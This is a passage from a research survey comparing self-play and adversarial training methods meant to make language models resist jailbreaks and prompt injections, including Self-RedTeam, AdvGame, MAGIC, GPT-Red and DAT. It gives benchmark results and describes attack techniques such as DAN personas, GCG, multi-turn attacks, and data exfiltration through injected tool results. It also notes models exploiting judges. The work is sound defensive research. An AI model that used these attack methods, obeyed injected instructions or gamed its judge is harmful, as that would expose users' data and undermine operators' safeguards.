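| Disguised harmless requests answered | 99.0 | 96.7 | 92.2 | 96.0 | 93.3 |
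| Wins in a conversation test | 27.1 | 18.9 | 16.9 | 26.6 | 26.1 |

Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning on any attacks at all. Self-play added a large further benefit on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training seeds. On HarmBench and DAN, self-play had a moderate advantage without the chat data and almost none with it. For the four models that started with their safety training intact, the two versions with chat data failed on 14.5% and 13.9% of HarmBench attacks and on 22.0% and 22.1% of DAN prompts. The version that Liu and colleagues recommend therefore gets most of its protection against HarmBench and DAN attacks from something other than an opponent that learns.

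Self-play also made the models slightly more likely to refuse disguised harmless requests. It used about 50% more training samples than the fixed attacks did, which may account for part of its lead. Results also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 8 points on WildJailbreak across eight trained versions of the copy of Llama without refusals.

### Private reasoning and varied attacks

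Private reasoning mattered far more for Llama than for Qwen. When Liu and colleagues removed it, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 52.8% of disguised harmless requests, and the copy without refusals answered 47.0%. Both had moved far towards refusing everything, even though the reward penalised this. The Qwen models without private reasoning still answered 89% to 96%, and they resisted attacks better than the recommended version. The 14-billion-parameter model failed on 3.5% of HarmBench attacks instead of 7.3%, and its conversation score was only half a point lower.

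Another control trained only the attacker, against a defender that never changed. Self-play attackers wrote attacks that were 17.8% more diverse in meaning than this attacker's. Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each type of attacker into 35 known strategies. The attacker with a fixed opponent wrapped the request in a detailed scenario 86.3% of the time, while no strategy made up more than 29.8% of the self-play attacks.

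Most of this difference seems to come from avoiding mode collapse. On a similar measure, self-play attackers were only 4.1% more diverse than the model before training. The attacker with the fixed opponent also kept the seed's intent only about half the time, so many of its apparent wins may have been invalid.

### Which attacks were new to the defender?

The 14 benchmarks differ greatly in how far they go beyond the training game.

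| Test | Where the attacks come from | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, adversarial part | A program that applies tactics found in real users' chats | The attacker, but not the dataset behind the requests |
| HarmBench, adversarial part | 15 attack methods, with stored attacks made against 22 other models | The attacker and many of the methods |
| DAN | Stored prompts that tell the model to adopt a persona without rules | The attacker |
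| X-Teaming | A live attacker that spreads its request over several messages | The attacker and the format |

WildGuardTest also contains disguised requests, but it comes from the same project as the judge used in training, so the model may have learned to follow that project's definition of harm. OR-Bench, StrongREJECT and parts of HarmBench and XSTest contain undisguised harmful requests, so they test whether a model refuses when it should, but not whether it can recognize harmful requests disguised in unfamiliar ways.

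The HarmBench attacks come from outside the game, so they count as unseen for the third claim. But their makers designed them to attack other models, many of them much older, so a defender that resists them may still be vulnerable to an attacker that adapts to the defender's answers.

X-Teaming comes closer to that. Its attacker plans an approach and revises it over three turns, whereas Self-RedTeam's models had trained only on single messages. After self-play, the attacker achieved 42% of 50 harmful goals against Llama-3.1-8B, down from 76%, and 62% against the smallest Qwen model, down from 88%. Against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, its success rate fell only from 88% to 80%, a difference of four goals. These figures compare each model with itself before training, so we can't tell from them whether self-play helped more than other safety training would have.

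Circuit Breaker, a method that involves no game, did better than self-play on some of the unseen attacks. It trains a model to disrupt its own internal activity when it begins to produce harmful text. Llama-3.1-8B trained this way failed on 5.0% of DAN prompts and 10.5% of HarmBench attacks, compared with 21.3% and 13.8% for self-play with chat data, and it answered harmless requests about as often. However, Circuit Breaker did worse on WildJailbreak and had almost no effect on Qwen, while Self-RedTeam worked on both model families with the same settings.

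### Separate adapters for attacker and defender

La Malfa and colleagues tested their objection by giving each role its own parameters. Their method, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, freezes the original model and adds two adapters (small sets of trainable weights). One adapter is active when the model attacks and the other when it defends, so updating one doesn't change the other. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the adapters add up to 250 million parameters, about 2% of the total. The game, the prompts and the judge are the same as in Self-RedTeam.

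| Qwen2.5 | WildJailbreak failures (%) | DAN failures (%) | HarmBench failures (%) | Reasoning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 94.9 | 67.7 | 24.1 | 74.5 |
| 3B, shared weights | 88.5 | 60.3 | 15.6 | 67.1 |
| 3B, separate adapters | 72.1 | 32.0 | 8.8 | 73.8 |
| 7B, before training | 89.7 | 61.3 | 23.4 | 85.0 |
| 7B, shared weights | 72.6 | 42.3 | 15.6 | 81.8 |
| 7B, separate adapters | 75.6 | 38.3 | 15.6 | 84.7 |
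| 14B, before training | 84.5 | 64.7 | 11.9 | 87.4 |
| 14B, shared weights | 66.1 | 46.7 | 5.6 | 87.8 |
| 14B, separate adapters | 70.6 | 44.6 | 9.3 | 87.4 |

Separate adapters were clearly better for the smallest model, about equal for the middle one, and somewhat worse on two of the three attack tests for the largest. This pattern is more consistent with interference that fades as models become large enough to keep the two roles apart. If sharing parameters were a fundamental obstacle, separate adapters should have helped at every size.

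Even the result for the smallest model is uncertain. In La Malfa and colleagues' tests, shared-weight training reduced its WildJailbreak failures by only 6.4 points, while Liu and colleagues reported a reduction of more than 30. The two teams' figures for the untrained models also differ, so they evidently ran the tests differently, and the shared-weight model may have been at a disadvantage. For the two smaller models, the table shows the best of four adapter settings. With another of those settings, training collapsed and the 7-billion-parameter model failed on every WildJailbreak and DAN attack.

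The experiment's adapters also changed two things at once, separating the roles and limiting how much training could alter the model. This limit probably helps explain why the smallest model kept its reasoning ability. A single adapter shared by both roles would have been a good control.

The evidence about attackers is stronger. La Malfa and colleagues gave each trained attacker 100 harmful requests to rewrite and sent the results to the same untrained Qwen model, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Attackers with their own adapters succeeded 35% of the time at the smallest model size and 24% at the middle size, compared with 18% and 9% for attackers that shared weights with their defenders. GPT-5.4's analysis suggests that the smallest shared-weight attacker often gave advice on improving the prompt instead of writing an attack, while the middle-sized one usually wrote a coherent attack but disguised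 it poorly.

When each method's attacker played the other method's defender, the separate attackers beat the shared-weight defenders 17% and 18% of the time at the two sizes, while the shared-weight attackers beat the separate defenders 6% of the time at both.

Sharing weights therefore seems to weaken the attacker, as La Malfa and colleagues argued, but a stronger attacker did not reliably produce a stronger defender. At the middle model size, the separate attacker succeeded against the untrained model more than twice as often as the attacker with shared weights. Yet the defender trained against the separate attacker did no better on HarmBench than the defender with shared weights, and slightly worse on WildJailbreak.

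Other teams separate the attacker and defender further. Wen and colleagues train two distinct models. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) does the same, and OpenAI trains its GPT-Red attacker against a varied group of defenders.

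## Does it help to train separate attackers against varied defenders?

AdvGame and MAGIC use fully separate attacker and defender models, and in tests their defenders resisted many attacks better than Self-RedTeam's did. But a defender trained against a frozen attacker had most of that protection, so training the attacker as well accounts for less of the gain than the main results suggest.

### AdvGame gives the attacker a different goal

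AdvGame, the system in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, trains separate attacker and defender models at the same time. The paper argues that a model that writes harmful attacks when given the right instructions is already unsafe to use as a defender.

As in Self-RedTeam, the attacker rewrites both harmful and harmless requests. The defender should help with the harmless ones and "deflect" the harmful ones, which means offering safe, related information instead of flatly refusing.

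The attacker's goal isn't the exact opposite of the defender's. In a zero-sum game, the attacker would gain from any bad response, including nonsense, which neither deflects nor helps. It could therefore win by confusing the defender with garbled text. AdvGame instead swaps the two goals, so the attacker wants help with harmful requests and deflection of harmless ones. These invented scores show the difference for a harmful request:

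| Defender's response | Defender | Zero-sum attacker | AdvGame attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflects | 9 | −9 | 1 |
| Gives harmful help | 1 | −1 | 9 |
| Writes nonsense | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero-sum attacker does best when the defender writes nonsense, whereas AdvGame's attacker does best when the defender gives harmful help, which is the failure the training is meant to find.

### Judging answers in pairs

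AdvGame's judge is a language model that compares two answers instead of scoring one, because earlier research had found language models better at such comparisons. A round runs as follows:

1. The attacker writes two versions of a request.
2. The judge checks whether each version keeps the original intent. A version that doesn't automatically loses to one that does.
3. The defender answers each version twice, and the judge picks the better answer in each pair.
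4. The judge compares the two versions by looking at the defender's better answer to each, so the attacker practises against a slightly stronger defender.
5. Both models train on their winning and losing texts.

For a winning text y_w and a losing text y_l, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\,\pi(y_l)}\right)$$

This method is called direct preference optimisation. Its formula resembles the one J-Zero uses to train its judge, but here the quantity in brackets measures how far the model has moved towards the winner and away from the loser since training began. At the start this quantity is 0, which gives an error of about 0.69. With β at 0.1, the error falls to 0.31 once the winner has become about 22,000 times more likely relative to the loser, which is only about 5% per token over a 200-token answer. Each further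 step reduces the error by less, so the formula has a built-in penalty for drift.

The researchers also generate the training texts with lagging copies of both models, each an average of that model's recent versions. This makes training steadier, because a sudden change in one model doesn't immediately affect the other.

### The learning attacker made the smallest difference

The researchers removed three parts of AdvGame, one at a time, and retrained Qwen2.5-7B.

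| Failures (%) | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker doesn't learn to attack | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No lagging copies | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

The attacker in the third row learned only to use the correct output format. The defender trained against it still achieved 99% of the full reduction in failures on HarmBench, 87% on WildJailbreak and 82% on DAN. Letting the attacker learn more than the format cut the remaining failures by about half on WildJailbreak and a third on DAN. WildJailbreak also supplied the training requests, so the largest benefit was on the test most similar to the training data. The two defenders had about the same general ability, but the comparison doesn't cover over-refusal.

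The other two changes hurt performance more. When the judge scored answers one at a time, rewards rose during training but test results got worse, which suggests that the models learned to exploit the judge. A reliable judge and stable training evidently mattered more here than an opponent that learns.

Another version of AdvGame is a closer test of whether separate models help. Like Self-RedTeam, it uses single scores and standard reinforcement learning, but it keeps AdvGame's separate models and swapped goals. With Qwen, it failed on 22.3% of WildJailbreak attacks, compared with 41.1% for Self-RedTeam. On HarmBench and DAN, the difference was only 2 to 5 points. The two systems also trained with different judges, so separation may not explain these differences. With Llama-3.1-8B, this version resisted nearly all the stored attacks but answered only 45.6% of disguised harmless requests.

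### AdvGame against other attackers

Paulus and colleagues also ran three existing attack programs directly against the trained defenders. PAIR and TAP use a language model to revise readable prompts. GCG uses the defender's parameters to search for text that doesn't have to be readable. The last column shows results for AdvGame's own attacker, which had ten tries at each harmful goal.

| Attack success on Qwen2.5-7B (%) | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
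|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 | 40.9 |
| AdvGame | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 | 11.3 |

The AdvGame defender resisted PAIR and TAP about as well as it resisted the opponent it had trained against, so its protection carried over to new attackers that write readable text. GCG, which writes unreadable text, succeeded more than twice as often, and AdvGame did no better against it than Self-RedTeam. Llama showed the same gap between attackers, with success rates of 9.1% for PAIR, 12.8% for TAP and 24.4% for GCG. The drift penalty keeps AdvGame's attacker writing readable text, so the defender never trains against unreadable attacks. The researchers chose this limit and leave those attacks to separate filters.

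Over-refusal rose more in Llama than in Qwen. The share of harmless but dangerous-looking requests that Llama answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, while Qwen's fell from 100% to 94.4%. The researchers think this happened because the Llama attacker was too weak to write many such requests, so its defender had few to learn from.

The game also reduced Llama's failures on DAN only slightly, from 49.3% to 42.0%. A method called LAT, which disturbs a model's internal activity during training instead of writing attacks, reduced DAN failures to zero on a closely related Llama model. LAT roughly matched AdvGame on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, and its model answered almost as many disguised harmless requests. AdvGame's clearest advantage over LAT is in usefulness. Its model answered 88% of plainly worded harmless requests, compared with 62% for LAT's, and scored twice as high on a test of open-ended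 answers.

### MAGIC trains its attacker first

Wen and colleagues also use two models in MAGIC, but train only one at a time. The defender learns for 15 steps while the attacker stays frozen, and then they swap.

The attacker is first trained to imitate 8,800 harmful rewrites and 20,000 harmless ones, so that it won't refuse to write attacks, as Llama sometimes did in Self-RedTeam. The harmful rewrites cover 20 strategies and come with reasoning from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The game then uses equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests.

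The rewards have the same two parts as in Self-RedTeam, but safety has a weight of 1 and the correct choice between refusing and answering has a weight of 0.5. On a harmless request, a safe answer therefore earns 1.5, a refusal earns 0.5, and a harmful answer earns −0.5.

### A learning attacker made MAGIC's defender less suspicious

Wen and colleagues compared the full method with two alternatives: a defender that trained on undisguised requests without an attacker, and a defender that faced the prepared attacker, which stayed fixed throughout training. The conversation score is the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo.

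| Qwen2.5-7B (%) | WildJailbreak failures | DAN failures | Disguised harmless requests answered | Plain harmless requests answered | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.1 | 32.7 | 99.2 | 94.0 | 33.7 |
| No attacker | 2.4 | 4.3 | 49.6 | 99.6 | 34.5 |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7 | 5.0 | 91.6 | 81.2 | 23.5 |
| Learning attacker | 19.8 | 4.3 | 96.8 | 94.5 | 33.2 |

The defender trained without an attacker learned to refuse almost any disguised request, including half of the harmless ones. (A summary table in the same paper lists its WildJailbreak failure rate as 12.7%, a figure probably copied from the next row.) Training against some kind of attacker helped the defender tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

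Letting the attacker learn raised WildJailbreak failures by 7 points, the opposite of AdvGame's result, but it also reduced over-refusal. If the harmful and harmless parts of WildJailbreak count equally, the defender responded correctly to 89.5% of requests after training against the frozen attacker and 88.5% after training against the learning one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures are 82.6% and 83.8%. On this test, training against the learning attacker changed which mistakes the defender made but did not make it much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

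The benefits were clearer in ordinary use. The defender answered more plain requests and regained the conversation score it lost against the frozen attacker. A learning attacker gets better at making harmless requests look dangerous, so it keeps penalising a suspicious defender.

The attackers' starting points may explain why AdvGame's and MAGIC's results conflict. AdvGame's fixed attacker had not been trained to attack, while MAGIC's could already use 20 strategies, so further training may have added less.

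### From MAGIC's own attacker to stronger ones

MAGIC's protection was weaker against attackers from outside its training game. Its own attacker succeeded on 58.0% of 600 harmful requests against the untrained Qwen, but on 9.0% against the MAGIC defender. In separate tests on HarmBench, training reduced PAIR's success rate from 44.4% to 25.3% and GCG's from 43.9% to 11.3%. The strongest program, AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds its own collection of strategies, still succeeded 54.7% of the time, down from 75.0%.

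Success fell even less for attacks spread over several messages. X-Teaming, the multi-message attacker used to test Self-RedTeam, had ten strategies for each of 158 harmful goals. It achieved 94.9% of the goals against the untrained model and 85.4% against MAGIC. Success fell by about five-sixths for the attacker used in training, a quarter for AutoDAN-Turbo and a tenth for X-Teaming, though the tests used different requests and judges.

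Wen and colleagues also found that an attacker that started without example rewrites came to rely on a few strategies, while one that started with examples began to combine strategies and use some that were rare or absent in the examples. Starting with examples may therefore help prevent mode collapse.

Late in training, neither side improved much, which Wen and colleagues describe as reaching an equilibrium. But progress would also stall if the attacker had stopped finding new attacks. AutoDAN-Turbo's success suggests that better attacks were available.

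### Keeping a record of old failures

A defender that trains only on the latest attacks may forget how to resist earlier ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, address this by storing failures and returning to them later. One pool holds attacks that beat the defender, and the other holds goals for which the attacker couldn't write a good attack. The system gives each stored item the priority

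$$(1 - \bar r) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n+1}}$$

where r̄ is the model's latest reward on the item, n the number of times it has practised it, N the size of the pool and c a constant. The first term favours hard items and the second favours neglected ones.

For example, in a pool of 1,000 attacks with c at 0.5, an attack has a priority of about 1.3 if the defender scores 0.1 on it and has practised it nine times. An attack has a priority of about 1.9, and so comes first, if the defender scores 0.4 on it but has not practised it again. An attack leaves the pool once the defender's reward on it is high enough.

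The average success rate of six kinds of attack on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 77.7% before training to 5.1% after training without replay, and to 2.0% with the full method, which includes replay. Most of the reduction therefore didn't depend on replay, but adding it removed more than half of the remaining failures. The training also had drawbacks, such as a drop from 91.6% to 87.2% on a set of school mathematics problems.

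In this system, one shared model did better than separate ones, which let through 6.2% of attacks. That contradicts the argument for separation in AdvGame and MAGIC. Together with La Malfa and colleagues' mixed results, it suggests that separation doesn't reliably make a defender more robust. Separation does have a practical advantage, because a developer can release the defender and keep the attacker private, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red.

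### A learning attacker against frozen ones

GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacker for finding prompt injections, began as a copy of GPT-5.5. Its training used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent commercial models. It is far larger than the other systems in this section.

The cleanest evidence for self-play comes from a smaller experiment in which OpenAI trained a small GPT-5-series model to resist direct injections. It compared three kinds of attacker on the same set of tasks:

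- a frozen model with instructions to attack
- a frozen model that could also test its drafts on the defender and revise them
- a model that learned alongside the defender

The second attacker can find a better attack during a round but retains nothing for later rounds, so the comparison separates the effect of learning from that of trial and error. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests.

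OpenAI published this result as a graph without exact figures, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge. The tests may also have favoured defenders that had practised against a learning attacker, because they were probably more used to attacks from trained attackers. The results were averaged over six collections of direct injections. Five came wholly or partly from attackers that OpenAI had trained in other runs, and the sixth came from people playing an online game.

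OpenAI also compared attackers from different stages of the same training run. Later attackers were better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender. If the two sides had only been countering each other's latest strategy, the later attackers should have lost some of their ability to beat older defenders.

### How GPT-Red trains

OpenAI builds GPT-Red's practice rounds from ordinary tasks, such as searching the web, reading email or writing code. A round runs as follows:

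1. Choose a task and a defender to carry it out.
2. Choose a goal for the attacker, such as getting private data out, and one place where an outsider could insert something, such as a search result or the body of an email.
3. Let the attacker test drafts on the defender and revise them, then submit a final version.
4. Check that the attack is valid. If it isn't, the attacker gets no reward.
5. Insert the attack and let the defender continue with its task.
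6. Reward each side and update both models.

The rounds use the same kinds of task as OpenAI's normal training, so whenever OpenAI adds a new kind of task, the attacker gets to practise on it too.

The validity checks limit the attacker to what a real outsider could do. For example, the attacker can change one tool response or a few unimportant files, but not the user's own instructions. Programs and language models check limits such as length and format. If the attacker replaces an image the defender needs, the new image must keep the relevant facts so the task is still possible. In the jailbreak rounds, OpenAI also rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask the defender to reword it.

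OpenAI calls these checks highly effective, but it bases this on reading examples rather than on a published error rate. It also found that attackers often exploited ambiguities in the rules or in the programs that enforced them, so some apparent failures may not have been real.

The rewards are usually asymmetric. In simplified form, they look like this:

| What the defender does | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward |
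|---|---|---|
| Obeys the injection | 1 | 0 |
| Ignores it and finishes the task | 0 | 1 |
| Ignores it but abandons the task | 0 | 0 |

A defender that refuses to do anything earns nothing, which addresses La Malfa and colleagues' objection that a defender could be safe but useless. The attacker also gains nothing by merely disrupting the task, for much the same reason that AdvGame's attacker gains nothing from nonsense.

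### Why GPT-Red faces many defenders

In preliminary experiments with only one defender, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI had earlier described a similar problem, in which automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work.

Training against more defenders might help because an attacker can't rely as easily on one trick. Suppose a trick works 90% of the time against one defender. An attacker that meets only that defender gains little by finding another trick. If it faces ten defenders equally often and nine resist the trick completely, the trick's success rate drops to 9%. To do better, the attacker has to find each defender's weaknesses, which it can do by testing drafts.

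Varying the defenders works only if they have different weaknesses, because a trick that beats all of them would still be the attacker's best choice. OpenAI found it most useful to include defenders that were highly robust to different kinds of attack.

To check whether the attacker was adapting, OpenAI trained an early version against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks that had beaten each defender on the other eight. These attacks didn't always work, so the attacker had tailored at least some of them to its opponent. OpenAI also trained some attackers without letting the defender learn. These attackers did well against the defender they had trained against but worse against new ones, and were more prone to mode collapse. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' result for an attacker with a fixed opponent.

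Variety among defenders doesn't guarantee variety among attacks. Several of OpenAI's test collections come from attackers that each specialised in one class of attack, but OpenAI can build a varied set by combining attacks from several runs.

### How strong an attacker did this produce?

Training against GPT-Red can help a defender resist new attacks only if GPT-Red finds weaknesses that other attackers might use. OpenAI therefore tested it in a copy of a public prompt-injection contest, with scenarios and goals that weren't in its training. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

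Part of this lead comes from being able to test drafts. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched people when it wrote a single attack and did much better when it could test and revise. GPT-Red's training also helped. When the two models tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten new scenarios, they did about equally well on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then got stuck while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

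GPT-Red also manipulated a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. OpenAI cautions that people may still be better at thinking of entirely new scenarios or kinds of attack.

### GPT-5.6 on familiar and unfamiliar attacks

OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate training material for GPT-5.6. Its main tests differ in how far they depart from that material.

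| Test | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | The scenarios | 0.05% succeeded |
| One hard class of direct injections | The individual attacks | GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%; GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% |
| Held-out indirect injections | Stronger attacks, new datasets or a whole new domain | GPT-5.6 resisted over 50% in every group, and up to 89% |
| Live attacks by GPT-Red in the contest scenarios | The scenarios, with attacks tailored to GPT-5.6 | Under 4% succeeded |
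| Stored attacks by people from the contest | The attackers | GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, apart from one misgraded case |

The third row looks much worse than the others, partly because OpenAI chose harder attacks for it. OpenAI ranked some of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out one dataset from each domain and all of agentic coding, where the model works with files and other software tools. Ambiguous cases and grading errors make a perfect score impossible on some of these tests, but a model that resists only slightly more than half of a group of attacks still has weaknesses. A real attacker would use the attacks that work best, so this row may be a better guide to the remaining risk than an average over all attempts.

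In the live exercise, GPT-Red could test its draft attacks on GPT-5.6 and adapt them. The 4% is an average over attempts, so an attacker with ten independent tries would succeed at least once about a third of the time. However, OpenAI tested the model without the other safeguards used in a product, and those safeguards should make real attacks harder.

### GPT-Red both trains and tests the model

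In every row except the last, the attacks come at least partly from GPT-Red or its relatives. GPT-5.6 may have learned to recognise how these attackers write, even in scenarios it has never seen. If so, the results would support the claim that GPT-5.6 resists the attacker it trained against, but would be weaker evidence that it resists other attackers.

The stored human attacks avoid this problem, but people wrote them before GPT-5.6 existed and couldn't revise them when they failed. They were also a fairly easy test, since people had beaten even GPT-5.1 in only 13% of scenarios. New attackers who can adapt to GPT-5.6 would be a harder test.

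It is also unclear how much of GPT-5.6's robustness comes from GPT-Red. Comparing it with GPT-5.1, which had some training against injections, can't isolate GPT-Red's effect because the two models also differ in general ability and much else. The models in between aren't clean comparisons either, because OpenAI trained them on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red, starting with GPT-5.2 according to its paper or GPT-5.3 according to its announcement. The rise from 5.2% to 95.9% is on a class of attacks that an early version of GPT-Red discovered, so training on such attacks is a likely cause. But OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with a copy of GPT-5.6 trained without them. The frozen-attacker experiment remains its best evidence that self-play itself helps, but it used a smaller model and a narrower set of tasks.

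OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 kept its normal abilities and that its added robustness doesn't come from refusing legitimate requests, but gives no figures for these tests. GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks and on attacks that use images or several messages, so robustness to text injections may not extend to those attacks.

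## What happens when the attacker is new or adapts to the defender?

The stored human attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted are a fixed test set. They once beat another model, or an earlier version of the same one, and a defender can pass by resisting those particular attacks. A real attacker can read the defender's reply, change whatever failed and try again. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

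### From one attempt to 25

Suppose each attack has a 4% chance of succeeding, which is about the upper limit that OpenAI gave for GPT-Red's live attacks on GPT-5.6. If the attacks are independent, the chance that 25 in a row fail is 0.96²⁵, or about 36%, so the attacker has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts aren't independent, partly because some tasks are easier to attack than others. The same 4% average can come from very different defenders:

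| Weakness behind the 4% average | Tasks broken within 25 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every task breaks on 4% of attempts | 64% |
| One task in ten breaks on 40% of attempts, the others never | 10% |
| One task in 25 breaks on every attempt, the others never | 4% |

An attacker that learns from its failures can exceed the 64% limit for one that learns nothing between attempts, because its twentieth attempt may be much stronger than its first.

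### Ordinary requests that training missed

Some attackers may not need many attempts. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) note that models can resist elaborate, optimised attacks but still answer the same harmful request when it is rephrased in the past tense or translated into another language. They took both examples from earlier research and didn't retest them.

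Their explanation is that adversarial training covers too little of the range of natural requests. It starts from a small, fixed set of harmful prompts and searches for the worst variation around each one, so it never reaches most of the ways people can word a request.

Their remedy, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), generates many more starting points:

1. Take 100 harmful goals, each with an example of a response that complies.
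2. Have a diffusion language model write 1,000 prompts that could have led to each response. This kind of model can fill a gap anywhere in a text, so it can work backwards from a response to a prompt.
3. Try the prompts on the defender and keep the 16 per goal that draw the most harmful answers, according to an automatic judge.
4. Shift the numbers that represent each prompt's words in the direction that makes the harmful response most likely, and train the defender to refuse anyway.

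In simplified form, the training solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x \mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\; \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) - \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{refuse}} \mid x+\delta)\Big]$$

where y is a harmful response, x a prompt from the diffusion model and δ the shift. A drift penalty on ordinary conversations protects the model's other abilities. Earlier methods also look for the worst δ, but they average over a fixed list of prompts.

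Hu and colleagues prove that the average error on the diffusion model's prompts differs from the average error on natural ones by at most 2Mε. M is the largest possible error on one prompt, and ε measures how far the two sets of prompts differ in their probabilities. If M is 1 and ε is 0.05, the difference is at most 0.1. The result is a reason to expect better generators to help, but it doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety because nobody knows ε for real language.

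They tested the defenders on 100 harmful goals from another benchmark. In the table, "shifts only" means step 4 applied to a fixed set of prompts, and MixAT is an earlier method that combines such shifts with GCG attacks. The scrambling attack tries 1,000 randomly garbled versions of a request, and the diffusion attack uses about 1,000 prompts made as in step 2. An attack counts as successful if at least one of its attempts works. "Any attack" also includes repeating the plain request 1,000 times.

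| (%) | PAIR | GCG | Scrambling | Diffusion | Any attack | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before | 30 | 39 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Shifts only | 13 | 4 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| MixAT | 3 | 4 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, before | 45 | 92 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 |
| Shifts only | 14 | 9 | 11 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
| MixAT | 2 | 5 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
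| DAT | 0 | 5 | 2 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

DAT cut the share of goals achieved by at least one attack from 100% to 36% for Llama and 18% for Qwen. But its lead over MixAT comes almost entirely from the diffusion attack, which uses the same method that produced DAT's training data. The other attacks together achieved at least 8% of the goals against DAT's Llama and at most 10% against MixAT's, so DAT had no clear advantage against them.

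Each part of the training mainly protected against its own kind of attack. When the researchers trained Llama on the diffusion prompts without the shifts, the diffusion attack succeeded on only 23% of goals, but scrambling still succeeded on 88%. The choice of prompts mattered too. At equal helpfulness, the diffusion attack succeeded on 22% of goals after training on the 16 most effective prompts per goal, and on 61% after training on the 16 least effective. These results support the idea that training should cover more natural requests, but they don't show that DAT fixes the past-tense and translation failures that motivated it.

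### 464 people against 13 models

Human attackers are harder to imitate in training, and a public contest lets many of them try at once. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest on the security company Gray Swan's platform, with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models.

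The organisers wrote 41 scenarios in which a model used tools, edited code or operated a computer screen. Each had a harmless task from the user, one place where an outsider could insert text, and a harmful action that the attacker tried to make the model take. In one scenario, the model had to check an inbox for urgent messages, and the attacker wanted it to mark a contract deadline as read. In all but a few scenarios, the attacker won only if the model also hid the harmful action from the user.

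Participants could read each response and revise their attack before submitting it for judgment. They didn't know which model they faced, because the site gave the models random names. They saw the conversation and the exact action they had to cause, which real attackers usually wouldn't see. But each attack had to work in a single turn, and most models ran without extended reasoning.

Every model failed against some attacks. The attacks' success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and was about 3.2% overall. Gemini failed at least once in each of the 37 scenarios of the main contest, and Opus did so in 13.

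The Opus result shows that real attempts are far from independent. At a 0.5% success rate, the 12,000 attempts against it produced about 60 successes. If those had been spread at random, they would have reached about 30 of the 37 scenarios. But participants chose where to focus, some scenarios were harder than others, and anyone who found a working attack could reuse it. One participant's template worked, with small changes, in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

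Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had beaten Opus worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A fixed test set collected from weak models could therefore give a strong model a perfect score even though a determined person could still beat it. Many of the stored attacks in the self-play studies were likewise collected from older models.

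### More attacks, but a weaker defence

The contest compared finished models, so it can't show which kind of training made them robust. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran a more controlled test of training on a learned attacker's successes. It used reinforcement learning to train two existing attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to inject instructions into a frozen model on 560 practice tasks. It then trained copies of the model on the successful attacks, using either reinforcement learning or imitation of the model's behaviour on clean tasks.

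PISmith was the stronger attacker. Against Qwen3-4B, it broke 68.75% of the practice tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

The test used 40 tasks from a different benchmark and three attacks absent from training. One attack used fixed injections, and the other two revised theirs over about 250 attempts per task. The first two columns below show the success rate of whichever attack succeeded most often.

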